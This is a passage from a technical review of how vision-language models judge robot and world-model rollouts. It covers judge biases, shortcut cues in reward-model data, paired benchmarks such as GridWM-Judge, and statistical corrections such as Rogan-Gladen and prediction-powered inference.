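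Zou and colleagues tried two kinds of reference text to reduce the bias. In the first, the judge answers the question itself and compares both candidates with its answer. In the second, called BIRCH, the judge corrects each candidate against the image, merges the corrected versions into a single text, and compares the original candidates with that text. These results are for GPT-4o.

| Method | All pairs | More informative answer preferred by people | Less informative answer preferred by people |
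|---|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% |
| Judge's own answer as reference | 65.1% | 80.7% | 31.8% |
| BIRCH | 75.8% | 90.1% | 45.3% |

Using the judge's own answer as a reference made it more cautious but slightly less accurate overall, because it began to reject true details that its answer didn't mention. BIRCH avoids this by checking every detail in the candidate answers, but it takes about twice as long. Weaker models gain less from BIRCH because they can't correct the answers reliably. LLaVA-1.5-13B, for example, improved only from 56.2% to 59.5%. Even with BIRCH, GPT-4o scored below chance on the pairs where the less informative answer was better.

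Writing criteria first worked well for Andrade and colleagues, but writing a reference answer failed here, probably because a reference answer is more specific. Broad criteria, such as "the agent should compare prices", leave room for many correct attempts, while a single reference answer can make a correct alternative look wrong.

Informativeness bias can have little effect on UNIVERSE because it answers with short, fixed labels. The bias is a greater risk for a success detector that reads an agent's own report along with the recording. Andrade and colleagues describe a case in which a judge approved an agent's answer even though nothing in the recording supported it.

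### Answering from the text

Tuning can teach a judge to ignore images too, if the text in the tuning data gives the answer away. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, studied reward models that read an image, a question and an answer and return a score, r. Each training example has one answer marked as better, and training minimises

L = −ln σ(r_better − r_worse), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

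The loss falls as the better answer's score rises above the worse answer's. As with UNIVERSE's loss, a model can lower it by using any cue that predicts the right answer, including a pattern in the wording.

Li and colleagues trained separate models on three datasets and tested each on new examples from the same dataset. They repeated this with the images removed.

| Image removed from | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
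|---|---|---|---|
| Neither training nor test | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| Test only | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |
| Training and test | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |

A model that never saw an image judged answers almost as well as one that always saw the image. The cause is clearest in POVID, which produced its worse answers by inserting false details into correct ones. These details often described things the question hadn't asked about, so a model could spot the worse answer by its irrelevant details. RoboReward's artificial failures carry a similar risk.

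The wording patterns didn't carry over to other datasets. With images included, models averaged 91.4% accuracy on the dataset used for training and 68.1% on the other two. The model trained on POVID fell from 100% to 47.8% on one of the others, slightly worse than guessing.

To check that the text was responsible, Li and colleagues split each new test set by whether a text-only model got the example right. The ordinary model, which saw the images, was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the examples the text-only model got wrong. Some of those examples may also be harder for other reasons, but such a large gap suggests that the two models relied on much the same cues.

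Their remedy trains a text-only model alongside the main one and gives each example the weight

w = L_text / (L + L_text)

where L_text is the text-only model's loss. Suppose the main model gives the better answer a probability of 0.7, for a loss of 0.36. If the text-only model gives it 0.9, its loss is 0.11 and the example's weight is about 0.23. If the text-only model gives it 0.2, its loss is 1.61 and the weight is about 0.82. Training therefore concentrates on the examples that need the image. Afterwards, the developer discards the text-only model, so the finished judge costs no more to run.

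Average accuracy on the other datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on the training dataset fell only from 91.4% to 90.2%. A developer who tested only on the training dataset would have rejected the judge that was more accurate on the others.

The reweighted reward model was also better at picking answers. In a separate test, Li and colleagues had a VLM write 64 answers to each question and used a reward model to pick one. Using the ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered the VLM's score from 43.4 without selection to 39.9, while using the reweighted model raised it to 44.5.

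### Learning which answers are common

A yes-or-no question can give away its answer even when the wording looks neutral. UNIVERSE's binary questions name either the right action or a randomly chosen wrong one, and the most common action appears in 35.5% of the validation clips. If half the questions name the right action and the other seven labels are equally likely to be the wrong one, the most common action would appear in 1,000 questions about 178 times as the right label and 46 times as a wrong one. A judge that had learned this pattern could answer "yes" whenever a question named that action and be right on 79% of those questions without looking at the video.

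The pattern reverses for rare actions. If an action made up 3% of clips, it would appear about 15 times as the right label and 69 times as a wrong one, so "no" would be the right answer 82% of the time. The judge could learn to reject rare actions, the opposite of agreement bias. Drawing wrong labels in proportion to each action's frequency would bring both figures much closer to 50%.

Open-ended and multiple-choice questions don't give this clue, but they still teach the judge which answers are common. Training pushes the judge's probabilities towards the true probability of each answer given the frames. By Bayes' rule,

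P(action given frames) ∝ P(frames given action) × P(action)

The last term is how often the action occurs in the tuning data. In the example above, the common action occurs about 12 times as often as the rare one. If sharp frames favour the rare action by 100 to 1, the judge should still choose the rare action. If blur reduces that evidence to 5 to 1, the common action becomes more than twice as likely as the rare one.

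That guess would be sensible for Skygarden footage with the same mix of actions, but often wrong on a map where the rare action is frequent. A lower-quality rollout makes the judge rely more on its priors, and a new environment makes those priors less accurate, so the two changes together could cause more errors than either alone.

The same tendency could distort a test of the world model. Hendriksen and colleagues chose tuning footage to match the gameplay on which WHAM was trained. If WHAM generates a vague movement after a common command, UNIVERSE may label it as the common action and score WHAM as correct. The same movement after a rare command would count as a failure. The test would then exaggerate the difference between WHAM's accuracy on common and rare commands.

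One-sided data has harmed two other judges. The RoboReward judge tuned without artificial failures got little training in recognising failure, and the program that Yadav and colleagues optimised only on flawed videos got little training in recognising videos without flaws.

Fixed answer lists may cause a related problem. The right answer to UNIVERSE's tuning questions is always one of eight actions or thirteen characters, never "none of these" or "unclear". If a character freezes, or its body blends into another character's, UNIVERSE hasn't been trained to report that and will probably name the closest label. The human study couldn't reveal this weakness for motionless characters because the researchers had removed those clips. Adding ordinary running and standing still to the tuning data, with "none of these" as the answer, would be fairly easy because the game's logs already record what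 the player pressed.

Dataset bias and weakness on rare behaviour are still unconfirmed risks for UNIVERSE. The human study is too small to confirm them or rule them out. An action that made up 3% of clips would appear about once among the 30 clips from a map and five times among the 180 from all six unseen maps. The 8,113 validation clips would contain about 243 examples of such an action, enough to measure an accuracy of 90% to within about four points. Hendriksen and colleagues could therefore check for weakness on rare actions in real Skygarden footage by scoring each action separately, without collecting or labelling new video.

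## Do verdicts follow what happened or how it was shown?

A judge that relies on expectations can score well wherever the expected answer is usually right. Researchers can expose this by testing the judge on pairs of recordings that differ in one known respect. The verdict should stay the same if only the appearance differs and change if the outcome differs. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents GridWM-Judge, a benchmark built on this principle that uses simple grid worlds, where the simulator records exactly what happened.

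### The principle

Zhang and colleagues call the principle state-conditional invariance and write it as

ŷ ⊥ φ | s

Let ŷ be the verdict, φ the presentation, and s what happened, including the task. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", and the bar means "given". Then ŷ ⊥ φ | s means that once you know what happened, knowing how it was shown doesn't help you predict the verdict. Equivalently, P(ŷ | s, φ) = P(ŷ | s).

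A judge that marks every recording as a failure satisfies this formula, so the judge must also pass a successful attempt and reject a failed attempt that closely matches it.

On a new game map, the snowy scenery belongs to φ, while the height at which a character lands belongs to s.

### One success and its matched failure

In the DoorKey environment, an agent picks up a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal square. To make the matched failure, the researchers return to the same starting layout, move or remove the goal, and replay the same actions. The agent still picks up the key and unlocks the door but no longer reaches the goal. The simulator confirms that the first attempt succeeds and the second fails. A judge that passes any attempt in which the door opens will pass both.

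Other changes leave the attempt alone and alter only how the judge sees it:

- The layout can be a single sheet of frames, like a comic strip, or a series of separate images.
- The frames can appear in their original order or in reverse.
- The pictures can have added noise or different colours, contrast, brightness or sharpness.
- The prompt can suggest that the attempt may have succeeded or that it may have failed.

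The main tests of these changes used three environments other than DoorKey. In one, the agent must open a red door before a blue one. Reversed frames from that environment show the same event only if their numbering still indicates which came first.

### Results on 432 pairs

The main measure is paired discrimination, the share of pairs in which the judge gets both verdicts right:

D = (1/G) Σ A_g C_g

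G is the number of pairs. A_g is 1 if the judge passes the success in pair g, and C_g is 1 if it rejects the failure. Each is 0 otherwise.

In the largest test of this kind, each judge saw a successful example of the task and then judged a separate attempt. The last three columns below follow from the first three by subtraction. They are approximate for any judge that gave invalid answers, because those count as wrong.

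| Judge | Successes passed | Failures rejected | Both right | Both passed | Both failed | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 63.7% | 61.3% | 35.9% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.0% | 53.0% | 32.2% | 39.8% | 20.8% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.3% | 93.3% | 8.8% | 2.5% | 84.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The outcome affected GPT-5.4's verdicts, since the model judged both attempts in a pair correctly far more often than it judged both incorrectly. But it gave both attempts the same verdict in about 61% of pairs. If the two verdicts had been independent, it would have judged both correctly in 0.72 × 0.53, or 38%, of pairs. The actual share was lower, so something the attempts had in common, such as the room or the route, probably pushed both verdicts the same way.

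Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked nearly every rollout as a failure, so it would have looked like an excellent judge, with 93% accuracy, on a test containing only failures. Qwen3-32B marked every rollout as a success, the extreme form of agreement bias.

Qwen3-32B may not have been able to process the images. In a separate test, it did not identify the agent's position in any of 144 frames, and its scores were identical to Qwen3-8B's. Both names normally refer to text-only models, while the versions that accept images are called Qwen3-VL. I would therefore treat this result as an example of how a constant answer affects the scores, not as evidence about VLMs.

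When Zhang and colleagues resample the 432 pairs individually, the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's paired discrimination is 27.8% to 36.6%. It widens to 22.6% to 46.1% when they resample whole environments. For Gemini 3 Flash, resampling environments gives an interval of 33.5% to 76.7%. A judge's average over these nine environment configurations therefore poorly predicts its performance in a new one.

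Small tests gave misleading results. In one test of 18 successful attempts, with no example for comparison, GPT-5.4 passed only one attempt, and the researchers classed it as a judge that fails everything. In an expanded version with 442 attempts and more environments, it passed 52%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still passed only 4%.

### The form of the answer changes the pass rate

Claude's strictness depended partly on the prompt. The researchers tried three prompts on the same pairs and images. One asked for a direct answer, one for a structured verdict, and one for a structured rationale as well.

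| Judge | Prompt | Successes passed | Failures rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Direct | 82.7% | 54.1% | 36.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Structured verdict | 70.4% | 52.0% | 26.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Structured rationale | 44.9% | 87.8% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Direct | 25.5% | 93.9% | 22.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Structured verdict | 69.4% | 81.6% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Structured rationale | 52.0% | 79.6% | 36.7% |

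The structured verdict more than doubled Claude's paired discrimination, so Claude must have been able to recognise many of the successes it rejected when answering directly. Asking for a rationale made GPT-5.4 much stricter, raising its rejection of failures from 54% to 88%, but hardly changed how often it got both verdicts right. A developer who looked only at its rejection of failures would think the rationale had made it a much better judge.

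### Is the problem seeing or judging?

Zhang and colleagues tested how many errors came from misreading the pictures by giving GPT-5.4 facts from the simulator on 98 pairs. The facts described the observable state but not the exact goal, the reward or the correct verdict. GPT-5.4's paired discrimination rose from 46.9% with pictures alone to 76.5% with the simulator's facts alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 60.2% to 92.9%.

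Better perception probably explains much of this improvement, but the facts also made the goal easier to identify. GPT-5.4 had to work out the goal from a successful example, and it did so correctly 40.5% of the time from pictures and 90.5% from facts. When the researchers resampled whole environments, the interval for GPT-5.4's gain included zero, so the size of the benefit in other environments is uncertain. Even when given the facts, GPT-5.4 got almost a quarter of the pairs wrong.

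### What layout, order and style did

Splitting the comic-strip sheet into separate images raised average paired discrimination across ten judges from 16.3% to 33.7%. Five judges improved and five stayed the same. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), but the test ignores ties, and the smallest two-sided p-value possible with the five remaining judges is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.0625. The lack of significance is therefore little evidence that layout doesn't matter.

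The comparison doesn't establish that layout matters, because the prompt wording, image packaging and run dates also differed between the two conditions. Whatever the cause, some of the changes were large. GPT-4o, for example, passed 28% of the successful attempts when the images were shown on a single sheet and 78% when they were shown separately. Across 1,620 matched comparisons of successful attempts, the verdict changed in 35.7%. But 277 answers went from wrong to right and 274 from right to wrong, so an average would have hidden nearly all of these changes.

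The other presentation changes had smaller effects. Each row covers 1,080 matched comparisons.

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Answers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 59 | 75 | 12.4% |
| Different style | 46 | 55 | 9.4% |
| Reversed order | 136 | 92 | 21.1% |

Zhang and colleagues split these results into 180 comparisons, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests. Some of the changed answers may reflect variation between runs. Judging the unchanged frames twice would measure that variation.

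*OSReward* (2026) describes a similar pattern for judges of computer-using agents. Varying which screenshots a judge received changed its accuracy by less than half a point but reversed 5% to 7% of its verdicts. These reversals matter little for a benchmark average but more for a developer who trains an agent on individual verdicts.

Frame order can also be part of what happened. *IsoVRBench* (2026) shuffles a video's frames and checks whether a reward model scores the original higher than the shuffled copy. People chose correctly every time, while six of nine reward models did no better than chance. The best, VideoReward, reached 60.8%. A judge this insensitive to frame order would probably pass the reversed-order test in GridWM-Judge easily. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that duplicating frames in expert robot videos raised the score from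 VIPER, an existing reward method, although the robot had made no more progress.

A judge may be using motion even if shuffling the frames leaves its accuracy unchanged. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) points out that the right answer may still be recoverable from the shuffled frames. A clean test needs two plausible videos that differ in the order of events, where that order changes the right answer.

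### Consistent because the answer never changes

Like two raters, a judge can agree with itself across two presentations because it gives nearly the same verdict every time. A judge that passed a random 5% of recordings would give the same verdict on both presentations about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for one that passed a random half.

In the small test with 18 successful attempts, GPT-5.4 passed one attempt in each layout, and its reported agreement between layouts was perfect. Gemini 3 Flash got both verdicts right in about two-thirds of pairs but had an agreement of only 0.71. A second table, which pools successes and failures, gives GPT-5.4 an agreement of 0.66, so its apparent consistency depends on which recordings are included.

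Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?*, found a more extreme case in Video-LLaVA, an early video model. They had it rate 4,000 written answers to questions about videos on a scale from 1 to 5, and it gave 3,917 of them a 4. Its weighted kappa with the reference ratings was about 0.02, compared with 0.44 for GPT-4o. The reference ratings came from a debate between text-only language models that had the correct answers, so the kappa values don't measure agreement with people.

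Adding more judges did not help. On a second set of videos, divided into 11 categories, Liu and Zhang let GPT-4o read other judges' reviews before giving its own rating. Its average kappa across the categories was about 0.41 alone, 0.23 with reviews from a mixed group, and 0.30 with reviews from judges chosen for their reliability in each category. Tuning Video-LLaVA barely helped either, and its ratings remained skewed toward high scores. These are old models, and they were rating text about videos, but the results are a reason not to treat several judges' opinions as independent evidence.

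### Would the same judge give the same score again?

A verdict can also change when the video and question stay the same. *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) measured this by running Gemini 3 Flash twice on 300 videos from six generators. For each video, the judge answered ten questions on each of up to 16 aspects of quality, such as motion smoothness, using a scale from 1 to 5. The score for each aspect was the average of its ten answers.

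Across 4,710 matched scores, the correlation between runs was 0.756 and the average difference was 0.44 points, which is a lot of variation for scores that already average ten answers. The differences mostly cancelled across videos, so no generator's overall average changed by more than 0.053 points, but the third- and fourth-place generators still swapped places.

Inbasekar and colleagues also report an intraclass correlation of 0.87, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between items rather than from rerunning the judge. They label it the reliability of a single run, but a single-run intraclass correlation can't be higher than the ordinary correlation, which is 0.756. The 0.87 is close to the 0.86 expected for the average of two runs, so a developer who runs the judge once should expect lower reliability.

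The judge rarely contradicted itself outright within a run. Only 43 of 4,716 sets of ten answers (0.9%) had the extreme spread that the researchers associate with contradictions such as scoring the same visible detail both 5 and 1. Random sampling probably causes part of the variation between runs, since the researchers left Gemini at its default temperature of 1.0. Always choosing the most probable answer would make the scores more repeatable, but the judge could then repeat the same mistake every time.

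On 120 of the videos, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave scores about one point lower than Gemini's on average, but the two judges' head-to-head comparisons ranked the six generators in the same order. With a pass mark of 4, four generators would pass on Gemini's average scores and none would pass on Claude's.

### From grid worlds to realistic video

Zhang and colleagues also tested two judges on 100 pairs in Habitat, a 3D simulator, using 18 synthetic indoor scenes. The failure in each pair used the same actions as the success, but those actions had a different effect on an object with moving parts.

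| Judge | Successful example shown? | Successes passed | Failures rejected | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | No | 28% | 90% | 23% |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 58% | 52% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 87% | 57% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 97% | 21% | 20% |

A successful example made both judges more lenient and less able to tell the two attempts in a pair apart, perhaps because a failed attempt can look much like the example. Given an example, Gemini 3 Flash got both verdicts right in 61% of pairs in the grid worlds but only 20% in 3D video. The tasks also differ, so the graphics may not be the only reason for the drop.

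In MiniWorld, another 3D simulator, ten judges averaged 54% accuracy at telling successes from failures. Reframing the prompt lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on a related test by 16 points and raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 12. These are overall accuracies, so they don't show how often a judge got both members of a pair right.

Judges of realistic video also need to be tested on both kinds of change, but the percentages from grid worlds probably don't carry over. A VLM may misread the small symbols in a grid world, whereas it has seen the objects in a kitchen many times. On the other hand, a missing goal square is easier to define than a failed grasp. Navasardyan and colleagues found that judges of robot video were reliable when a failure was clear from which object had moved. When success depended on physical contact, the judges were close to chance, and none exceeded 60% balanced accuracy on contact-heavy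 assembly tasks.

The pairs also contain none of the faults of a generated rollout, such as a hand that changes shape. Mild noise and colour changes are not a substitute for those faults. Zhang and colleagues didn't tune any judges, so their results can't show whether tuning on one environment makes verdicts depend more on its appearance.

Minimal Video Pairs, a 2025 benchmark, uses paired tests on more realistic video, with both real and simulated footage. Each pair consists of two nearly identical videos with the same question but different right answers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) explains that a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. The best models at the time scored 40.2%, according to *Embodied AI Agents* (2025).

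Making such pairs with a world model is harder. *The Flip Test* (2026) gave video models two nearly identical starting frames that should lead to opposite outcomes, such as a seesaw tipping one way or the other. Among the pairs with clear results, the models generated the same outcome for both frames in 72% of real scenes and 89% of simulated ones. When both videos show the same outcome, a judge is right to give them the same verdict, so someone has to label what each video shows before using the pair to test a judge.

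## How can a judge's scores in a new environment be checked and corrected?

An imperfect judge can help estimate how often a policy succeeds if the developer knows how often the judge makes each kind of mistake. The standard correction calculates the success rate from the judge's pass rate, sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity and specificity can change in a new environment, so the developer has to measure them again there.

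### From pass rate to success rate

Let θ be the true success rate. The judge passes the true successes it recognises and the failures it wrongly approves, so its expected pass rate p is

p = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judges that score text, and the algebra is the same for video.

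For example, if a judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity passes 70% of rollouts, the corrected success rate is 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. But if the judge's specificity in the new environment is 55%, the true rate is 0.25/0.50, or 50%. A developer who used the old specificity for the correction would overstate the success rate by almost 17 percentage points.

A small check may not reveal a change of that size. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) describes a test of a judge on 48 real robot recordings, half of them successes. The judge passed all 24 successes and wrongly passed six of the 24 failures. Its measured specificity was 75%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 55% to 88%. If the judge had perfect sensitivity and passed 70% of rollouts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 66% across that interval. The test also used real recordings, although the judge's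 job was to score generated video.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the variance of the corrected rate:

Var(θ) = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

Here q₁ is sensitivity, q₀ is specificity, n is the number of judged rollouts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of successes and failures that people have labelled. The denominator shrinks quickly as the judge gets worse, which widens the margin of error. With 1,000 judged rollouts and 100 randomly chosen labelled ones, the margin is about 8.5 points for the judge with 80% specificity and 16 points for the one with 55%. Using only the 100 human labels would give margins of 9.2 and 9.8 points respectively, so the labels alone are more precise than the weaker judge's corrected score.

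### When the worse policy ranks higher

Developers often care more about which policy is better than about its exact success rate. If the judge had the same error rates on every policy, it would still rank them correctly. In this example, its sensitivity is 95% on both policies, but it approves more of policy A's failures than of the other policy's.

| Policy | True success rate | Judge's specificity | Judge's pass rate | Corrected using 80% specificity |
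|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 55% | 70% | 66.7% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 65% | 60% |

The judge scores policy A above policy B although A succeeds less often. This could happen if A tends to put the cup just beside the plate, while B's failures are obvious because the arm never reaches the cup. A would outrank B whenever the judge's specificity on A's rollouts fell below 65%. Applying the same correction to both policies widens A's false lead from 5 points to 6.7.

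Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this with a text judge. Mistral Large judged answers to biology questions from two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The table gives Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points.

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
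| Rogan-Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction turned a modest error into a very large one, and its interval did not reflect the error. Separate corrections removed this overconfidence but produced an interval too wide to use. Only prediction-powered inference, explained below, got the direction right, but its interval still missed the true value.

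The judge's error rates on each model's answers would have shown that a shared correction was risky. Sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, the denominator of the correction, was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting this quantity for each model, and the difference between models with an interval. But a small difference doesn't make a shared correction safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind when the two models were almost exactly level.

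### What correlations with real robots measure

Several robotics studies report that judge scores from world-model rollouts closely track results on real robots. *RoboWorld* reports a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard. The correlation was calculated from averages for eight policies, each based on roughly 520 of the study's 4,186 rollouts, rather than from individual verdicts.

A high correlation between averages doesn't require accurate scores. The pass-rate equation is a straight line whose slope is the same multiplier (sensitivity + specificity − 1) that shrinks the measured gap between two policies. If the judge's error rates are the same for every policy, its pass rates will correlate perfectly with the true success rates, apart from sampling noise. This is true even for a judge with 60% sensitivity and 50% specificity, which is barely better than guessing. The correlation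 is therefore evidence that errors affected the policies similarly, which a ranking requires, but it is little evidence that any policy's score is right.

The 0.989 correlation also uses average scores rather than success rates. GPT-4o scored each rollout from 0 to 5 and was prompted to give partial credit when the world model broke down. A rollout could still earn a 4 if the robot had started to handle the right object before the video failed. This is a sensible way to avoid penalizing a policy for the world model's faults, but the average score can't be read as the share of tasks completed. With success rates, the correlation was 0.901 using GPT-4o and 0.876 using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Because there are only eight policies, the approximate 95% interval for the 0.901 correlation is wide, from 0.54 to 0.98.

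*RoboWorld* also tested unfamiliar settings by using an image-editing model to turn the starting scenes into places such as a spacecraft, a mine tunnel and an underwater station. The scores still had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard. However, the leaderboard comes from ordinary scenes, and no real robot worked in the edited ones. The result shows that new backgrounds hardly changed the ranking, but it is unknown whether that ranking would be right in a real mine.

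Other high correlations also come from small sets of averages. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.983 across six policies, each averaged over 90 sessions, with GPT-5 as the judge. The video company Runway reports 0.986 for a subset of policies in its own world model, and says its study tests ranking rather than absolute success rates.

The evidence on absolute success rates is less encouraging. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an early version of the WorldGym paper, compared success rates in a world model, as judged by GPT-4o, with true rates in the LIBERO robot simulator. It tested the OpenVLA policy on four groups of tasks, then added random noise to the policy's actions.

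| Policy and tasks | True success rate | Rate in the world model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 91% | 69% |
| OpenVLA, Object | 72% | 56% |
| OpenVLA, Goal | 56% | 28% |
| OpenVLA, Long | 47% | 16% |
| Low noise, all tasks | 9% | 50% |
| Medium noise, all tasks | 6% | 28% |
| High noise, all tasks | 0% | 12% |

Quevedo and colleagues point out that success rates in the world model put the four task groups in the right order, and likewise the three noise levels. But the order is wrong when the two sets of results are combined. Averaged over the four task groups, the original policy succeeds about 67% of the time in reality and 42% in the world model. The low-noise policy succeeds 9% of the time in reality and 50% in the world model. Given the standard errors, the low-noise policy's 8-point lead in the world model could be chance, but the world-model scores still fail to show the original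 policy's true lead of 57 points.

They suggest that the world model tends to generate false successes when a policy's actions differ from those in its training data. GPT-4o rarely passed failures in real or simulator footage, which supports this explanation, although they didn't report its error rates on generated video. If the explanation is right, the judge may have described the video correctly. Labelling more generated clips wouldn't expose the problem, because people would see the same false successes. Estimating success on the real robot therefore requires some real attempts. A rollout then counts as a "false pass" if the judge passes it but the matching real attempt fails.

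The later version, *WorldGym* (Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), tested policies built for real robots and found that success rates in the world model correlated highly with real ones and preserved the policies' relative rankings. A third-party summary, Papernotes' *WorldGym*, gives the correlation as 0.78. This is lower than RoboWorld's correlation, but it doesn't necessarily mean that WorldGym is less accurate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* uses the WorldGym protocol to compare 51 policy-task combinations, and if the 0.78 comes from a similar comparison, each point averages far fewer rollouts than RoboWorld's and is much noisier.

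World models can also inflate scores without changing how policies rank. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), policies made more progress on tasks in both world models tested than on the real robot, but scores from the better model still followed the real trend across policies. A developer could use such scores to choose which policy to test next, but not to decide whether it is reliable enough to deploy.

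### Combining human labels with the judge's verdicts

If people can label some rollouts from the new environment, there is a more efficient method than measuring error rates and applying the Rogan-Gladen correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the judge's average score on a large unlabelled set and subtract its average error on a small labelled one:

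θ = (average of f over N judged rollouts) − (average of f − Y over n labelled rollouts)

Here f is the judge's verdict and Y is the human label, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The variance is

Var(θ) = σ²(f)/N + σ²(f − Y)/n

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of Var(θ). Judging more rollouts shrinks the first term, but only more labels or a better judge can shrink the second.

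For example, a team might have 1,000 judged rollouts and another 100 that people have labelled, of which 50 are successes. On the labelled rollouts, a lenient judge makes 22 false passes and 3 false failures, while a more accurate judge makes 3 false passes and 2 false failures.

| | Lenient judge | Accurate judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the 1,000 rollouts | 70% | 51% |
| Average error on the 100 labelled rollouts | +19 points | +1 point |
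| Estimated success rate | 51% | 50% |
| Variance of f − Y | 0.214 | 0.050 |
| Margin of error | ±9.5 points | ±5.4 points |
| Margin from human labels alone | ±9.8 points | ±9.8 points |
| Human labels needed for the same precision | 106 | about 330 |

Both estimates are close to the truth, so the method removes even a large bias. But the lenient judge's 1,000 verdicts help only as much as six extra human labels would, while the accurate judge makes 100 human labels as useful as more than 300.

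A very poor judge can make the estimate less precise than human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this with a weight, λ:

θ = average of Y on the labelled rollouts + λ × (average of f on the judged rollouts − average of f on the labelled rollouts)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The software picks the λ that minimizes the estimate's variance. For the lenient judge, that is about 0.53, which narrows the margin from 9.5 points to 8.4 and makes the labels as informative as 136 labels would be without the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased.

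The judge must also be chosen without using the labels that will correct its scores. If a developer tries ten prompts on the 100 labelled rollouts and keeps the one with the fewest errors, the judge will look better on those rollouts than it is, and the correction will need a separate set of labelled rollouts.

### How many labels can a judge save?

However much video the judge scores, tuned prediction-powered inference can make each human label worth at most 1/(1 − ρ²) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. This limit follows from the variance formula. For the lenient judge, ρ is 0.54, so 100 human labels are worth at most about 141. For the accurate judge, ρ is 0.90 and the limit is about 530.

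The Rogan-Gladen correction has a stricter limit. Lee and colleagues prove that, when a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and there are many human labels, both must exceed about 85% for the corrected score to be more precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. Even at 90%, the correction helps only if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven text judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, met their condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, so the same judge can be worth using on one task and not on another.

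A judge with sensitivity and specificity below 85% can still be useful. The Rogan-Gladen correction uses the labels only to measure the judge's error rates. If the labels come from the new environment, they also provide direct evidence of the success rate there, and it makes little sense to discard it. At a true success rate of 50%, a judge with 85% sensitivity and specificity saves no labels under the Rogan-Gladen correction, but with tuned prediction-powered inference it can make 100 labels as informative as up to 196 labels without the judge.

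### Can labels from the old environment be reused?

Rogan-Gladen has the advantage that its labels can come from rollouts with a different success rate. Suppose a judge with 95% sensitivity and 80% specificity scored rollouts in an old environment, and human labels showed that 80% of the attempts succeeded. False passes and false failures would each make up 4% of the rollouts, so they would cancel out and the judge's average error would be zero.

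In the new environment, 50% of attempts succeed. If the judge's error rates haven't changed, it passes 57.5% of attempts. Rogan-Gladen recovers the true 50%, but prediction-powered inference with the old labels makes no correction and gives 57.5%. If the judge's specificity instead drops to 55%, it passes 70%. Prediction-powered inference then gives 70% and Rogan-Gladen 66.7%, so neither method recovers the true rate from the old labels.

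Lee and colleagues state the conditions under which each estimate is correct. The last row adds abstention, where the judge passes uncertain cases to a person.

| Estimate | What must hold |
|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | False passes and false failures cancel out in the new environment |
| Old human labels alone | The success rate hasn't changed |
| Prediction-powered inference | The judge's average error is the same on the labelled and unlabelled rollouts |
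| Rogan-Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity haven't changed |
| Abstention | The judge's confident verdicts are still as accurate as before |

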